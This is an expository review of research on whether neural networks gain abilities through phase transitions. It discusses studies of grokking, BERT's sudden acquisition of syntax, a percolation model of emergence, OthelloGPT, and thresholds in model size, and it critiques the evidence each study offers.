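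Bi and colleagues trained 50 networks for each combination of 13 moduli (53 to 251) and ten training shares. As the modulus grew, the order parameter rose over a narrower range of training shares. They also calculated a ratio that describes how results vary between seeds. Its curves for different moduli crossed near a training share of 39 percent, as expected if all the moduli share one transition point. The largest variation between seeds kept growing with the modulus. A second set of runs, with moduli up to 397, strengthened both findings.

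This is much better evidence for a phase transition than one steep curve. But the problem grew while the network stayed the same size. The amount of training data also grew, because 39 percent of all sums is about 1,100 examples for a modulus of 53 and 24,600 for a modulus of 251. The transition point can't be a constant of modular addition, since Nanda and colleagues' network generalized from 30 percent of the sums. Bi and colleagues could not determine whether the order parameter changes continuously or with a jump in the limit. One of their measures gave slight evidence of a jump, but the runs with different seeds did not split into two groups, as they should if two phases coexist.

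*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) does vary network size, testing networks with 0.82 million, 19 million and 85 million parameters. Its control parameter is the strength of weight decay, and it tracks whether and when a network groks. It acknowledges that three strengths and ten seeds for each combination provide too little data for a full test of how the transition scales with size. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) reports that bursts of change around grokking follow a scaling law as the system grows. However, it measured that law over 500 epochs on either side of the transition, so the exponent is an average over two different regimes.

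### The sudden arrival of syntax

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words in text. BERT has many attention heads, each performing its own attention operation. During training, some heads specialize in grammatical relations. If the hidden word is "nests", for example, one head may focus on the adjective "ugly" and another on the verb "builds".

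Chen and colleagues trained BERT with three random seeds. In every run, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. At the start of this drop, the attention heads abruptly began to link words that are grammatically related. Shortly afterwards, the model began to improve on BLiMP, which tests whether it prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair.

To find out whether the heads matter, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss that either rewarded or penalized attention to grammatical partners. After 100,000 steps, the results were as follows:

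| Attention to grammatical partners | Loss | BLiMP score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75 |

The penalty prevented both the sudden change in the heads and the grammatical improvement that normally follows. This is good evidence that the grammatical ability depends on something the penalty removed, but weaker evidence that the model lost grammar as such, because the penalty discourages attention to a word's grammatical partners for any purpose. The meanings of "ugly" and "builds", for example, also help the model guess "nests".

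The model's capability also depends on the rest of the network. Across seeds, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how well the heads followed syntax and how capable the model was. Rewarding attention that followed syntax made the loss much worse without improving the BLiMP score. The heads also compete with some other way of filling in words, which the model picks up at around 6,000 steps if the penalty is in force. When Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty well before that point, the heads still changed suddenly later on, but when they waited too long, the heads never did. This dependence on order resembles Lewes's claim about stages of development rather than his definition of an emergent.

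The evidence that these changes were abrupt is the shape of the curves, which stayed steep when Chen and colleagues used continuous measures instead of scores with a threshold. Their method for dating the changes can't show that they were abrupt, because it looks for the point where a curve bends most sharply over a fixed interval, and even a gentle curve has such a point.

### When scattered facts join up

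In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) call an ability emergent only if the model suddenly improves at several tasks together and, at the same time, learns some structure in the data that helps with all of them. To test this definition, they invented a language whose structure they knew completely.

The language had 900 entities, such as people and objects, and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. A man could be tall and could walk, but a telephone could not. A small transformer trained on new sentences at every step, so it could not memorize a fixed set of examples first, as networks do in grokking. It learned in three phases:

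1. It learned the grammar within about 100 steps.
2. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and its score on this rose from almost zero to nearly perfect. Soon afterwards, it also got better at putting scrambled sentences in order.
3. After roughly 10,000 steps, it began to learn which descriptions fit which entities. Its score had been not far above the 10 percent expected by chance and eventually reached 30 to 35 percent.

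Memorizing the pairs in the training sentences would have given a score of at most 20 percent in the last phase. The model must therefore have inferred some pairs it had never seen.

Lubana and colleagues explain this last phase with percolation theory, which describes how separate clusters in a network of links join up. They link an entity to a property whenever the two occur together in training. If the data link "man" to both "walk" and "tall", and "lawyer" to "tall", a path runs from "lawyer" through "tall" and "man" to "walk". One can then guess, without having read it, that lawyers walk. No path leads from "lawyer" to "ring" if only telephones ring.

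When there are few links, nearly all clusters are small. For E entities and K properties linked at random, a very large cluster starts to form when the proportion of possible links that are present reaches about

1/√(EK).

That proportion amounts to √(EK) links. For one class of 90 entities and 1,800 properties, this is about 400 of the 162,000 possible links. Four times as many properties would require twice as many links. In the experiments, adding descriptive properties delayed the last phase without affecting the earlier ones. Lubana and colleagues report that the theory predicts how the transition shifts.

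The theory probably predicts how the transition moves better than it predicts where the transition occurs. Before the score rose sharply, the model may have seen up to 15 percent of the pairs in a class, about 60 times the proportion at the threshold. The model evidently does not use a link as soon as it appears in the data.

Percolation also describes the data rather than the network. It shows when the training sentences contain enough information to infer the missing pairs, but many different mechanisms could make that inference. Lubana and colleagues relied mainly on the model's output to identify the structure it had learned, and they tested their explanation by changing the language, not by altering a mechanism inside the model. The theoretical transition sharpens as the number of entities and properties grows, which is the size of the problem and not of the network.

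### A board or a bag of rules?

In Othello, players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over any lines of the opponent's discs that they trap. OthelloGPT, the network that learned to predict legal moves, received only lists of earlier moves, but researchers could still read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. Krakauer and colleagues consider this a possible case of emergence through compression, since the position on the board summarizes everything about the earlier moves that affects which moves are now legal.

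Krakauer and colleagues have two reservations. First, a later study found that the supposed board was a large "bag of heuristics", or many local rules. One such rule might be that if a player has just moved to a certain square and the next square was occupied, a particular disc has changed colour. Second, they think the evidence is weak that the internal board causes the predicted moves.

A collection of local rules can still produce a readable board, so reading the squares can't show which account is right. A better test compares the network's predictions after two sequences of moves that lead to the same position with the same player to move. The predictions should match if the network relies on a board, because the order of the moves doesn't matter once the position is fixed, but they may differ if it relies on local rules, especially in unusual games. Predicting legal moves well in ordinary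 games is not enough to show that the network relies on a board, and Krakauer and colleagues cite work showing that accurate next-token prediction is unreliable evidence that a model has recovered the world behind the text.

### Words in a tiny Shakespeare model

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) looked for a transition in what a model writes. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare, one character at a time, with five seeds. They counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text.

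Between epochs 230 and 250, several statistics changed together while the loss continued to fall smoothly. The average length of correct words began to rise from about 1.5 letters towards 2.5. The variety of incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply. The model increasingly wrote "you" instead of fragments such as "y" and "yo".

Hong and Hong split the output into windows of 21 words and counted the correct and incorrect words in each. Their main order parameter is the variance of these counts divided by their mean. This ratio started near 1 for correct words and fell, while for incorrect words it started low and rose towards 1. They interpret this as a sign that correct words had become regular and mistakes random.

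The swap has a simpler explanation. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the number of correct words in a window has mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q), so the ratio of variance to mean is 1 − q. For incorrect words, the ratio is q. When q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The swap can therefore happen just because the model writes more correct words, and the change in q could be gradual.

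This doesn't explain away the change in word length or the peak in incorrect words. Hong and Hong have shown that the model's writing changed fairly quickly. But they did not examine its internal activity or repeat the experiment with models of other sizes, so they have not shown that the network reorganized.

### Training time is not model size

The studies use the term "phase transition" for changes along quite different axes:

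| Study | Control parameter | Order parameter | Does the change sharpen with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Training time | Accuracy on unseen sums | Not tested |
| Bi and colleagues | Share of sums used in training | Concentration of activity in five directions | Yes, as the modulus grows |
| *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* | Strength of weight decay | Whether a network groks | Too few data |
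| Chen and colleagues | Training time | How well heads link grammatical partners | Not tested |
| Lubana and colleagues | Amount of training data | Grammar and correct pairings | In the theory, as the language grows |
| Hong and Hong | Training time | Word statistics | Not tested |

Training time is an unusual control parameter. A physicist can hold a magnet at one temperature until it settles, then warm it up again, but a network changes at every training step, and nobody can run training backward to return it to an earlier state. A sudden change during training therefore has to be explained by how learning proceeds.

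Berti and colleagues describe one such explanation, by Zucchet and colleagues (2025). Singling out a relevant token through attention doesn't help until other weights have partly learned to use that token, but those weights learn slowly until attention singles it out. Progress is therefore slow at first, and then each part speeds up the other. The theory predicts that repeating the relevant token in the prompt shortens this slow phase, and in experiments repetition made learning two to four times faster.

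Wei and colleagues' definition concerns models of different sizes, which most of these experiments did not compare. But a change during training can also produce a jump between sizes. Suppose that a small, a medium and a large model gain an ability through the same internal change, after 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000 training steps respectively. If developers stop every run at 15,000 steps, only the large model has the ability, so it counts as emergent. If they stop at 50,000 steps, all three models have it, so it doesn't count. A jump between sizes may therefore reflect how long developers trained the models, even if the ability has no minimum size.

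A network can also lose an ability with more training. Berti and colleagues report that Singh and colleagues (2025) watched a two-layer transformer acquire in-context learning and later replace it with another strategy. The attention heads in the second layer kept the same job, while those in the first layer began attending to something else.

One study in the survey did vary model size. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the text, a model memorized almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. They also found a critical model size when the share was held fixed. The control parameter here is the share of biographies or the model size, and the order parameter is the amount of biographical knowledge learned.

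Gu and colleagues explain this by treating a model as a learner with limited capacity, which goes wherever it reduces the loss most. Rare facts get none until the model is large enough that storing them pays better than further improvement on web text. The frequency a fact needs before a model of size M learns it is proportional to

M^(−(α+1)),

where α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. If α were 0.3, doubling the model's size would cut the required frequency by a factor of about 2.5. The formula also held for facts from Wikipedia in several families of models. It is a real theory of a threshold in model size, but it describes an ideal learner and doesn't identify the mechanism that stores a fact. And because it predicts the threshold, it removes one of Wei and colleagues' reasons for calling the new knowledge emergent.

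### What carries over to large models

The methods of these experiments apply to large models better than the results do. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to understand a small network trained on one task, and they point out that larger models use more and larger mechanisms for much harder tasks. So finding a compact mechanism for modular addition gives no reason to expect one for a task such as legal reasoning.

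Researchers have nevertheless found some structured mechanisms in large models. Yang and colleagues (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues summarize, studied patterns such as "cat dog cat" (ABA) and "cat dog dog" (ABB). In models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, attention heads in early layers turn the words into something like the variables A and B. Heads in middle layers predict the next variable in the pattern, and later heads convert it back into a word. A simple decoder could distinguish A from B with more than 98 percent accuracy, even for words it had not been trained on.

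Yang and colleagues also intervened on the heads, so their evidence goes beyond tracking. The variables screen off only the identity of the words, not the weights. Four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, lacked reliable heads of the first kind and did poorly on the task. Berti and colleagues take this as a sign that the mechanism emerges beyond some threshold of size or training data. But GPT-2 is an older model with different training data, so we can't tell from this comparison whether size made the difference.

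The survey describes a study of multi-digit arithmetic in which models store partial results digit by digit, with an important change at around the tenth layer. This method is closer to carrying digits than to looking up memorized sums, but it becomes unreliable for long sequences.

Grokking may also occur in large models. Li and colleagues (2025) found that a language model with 7 billion parameters kept improving on tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge after its training loss had levelled off. Each layer of the model sends each token to a few of its many smaller networks, and the routes that different texts took became more alike as training continued. Measures of the routes had correlations above 0.97 with test accuracy, but these correlations don't show what altering the routes would do. The improvement also came at different times for different groups of data, whereas in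 modular addition it came in a single jump.

Elhady and colleagues (2025) continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on Basque, once with some English mixed in and once without. The two versions predicted Basque text almost equally well, yet their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven percentage points. The version without English had lost most of its in-context learning, and after 1,000 steps its weights had moved about 15 times as far from their starting values as the other version's. Limiting that movement restored the missing abilities without any English. Du and colleagues had found that once a model's loss is known, its size adds almost nothing to predictions of its performance, but in this experiment the changes to the weights still mattered.

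Some abilities of large models may have no short description. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at Anthropic who traced the steps behind a language model's answers and found "massive complexity underlying the model's responses even in relatively simple contexts". Describing the mechanisms faithfully apparently required an enormous graph of causes. Researchers might be able to shrink that graph if they found better variables, as they did with the five frequencies for modular addition.
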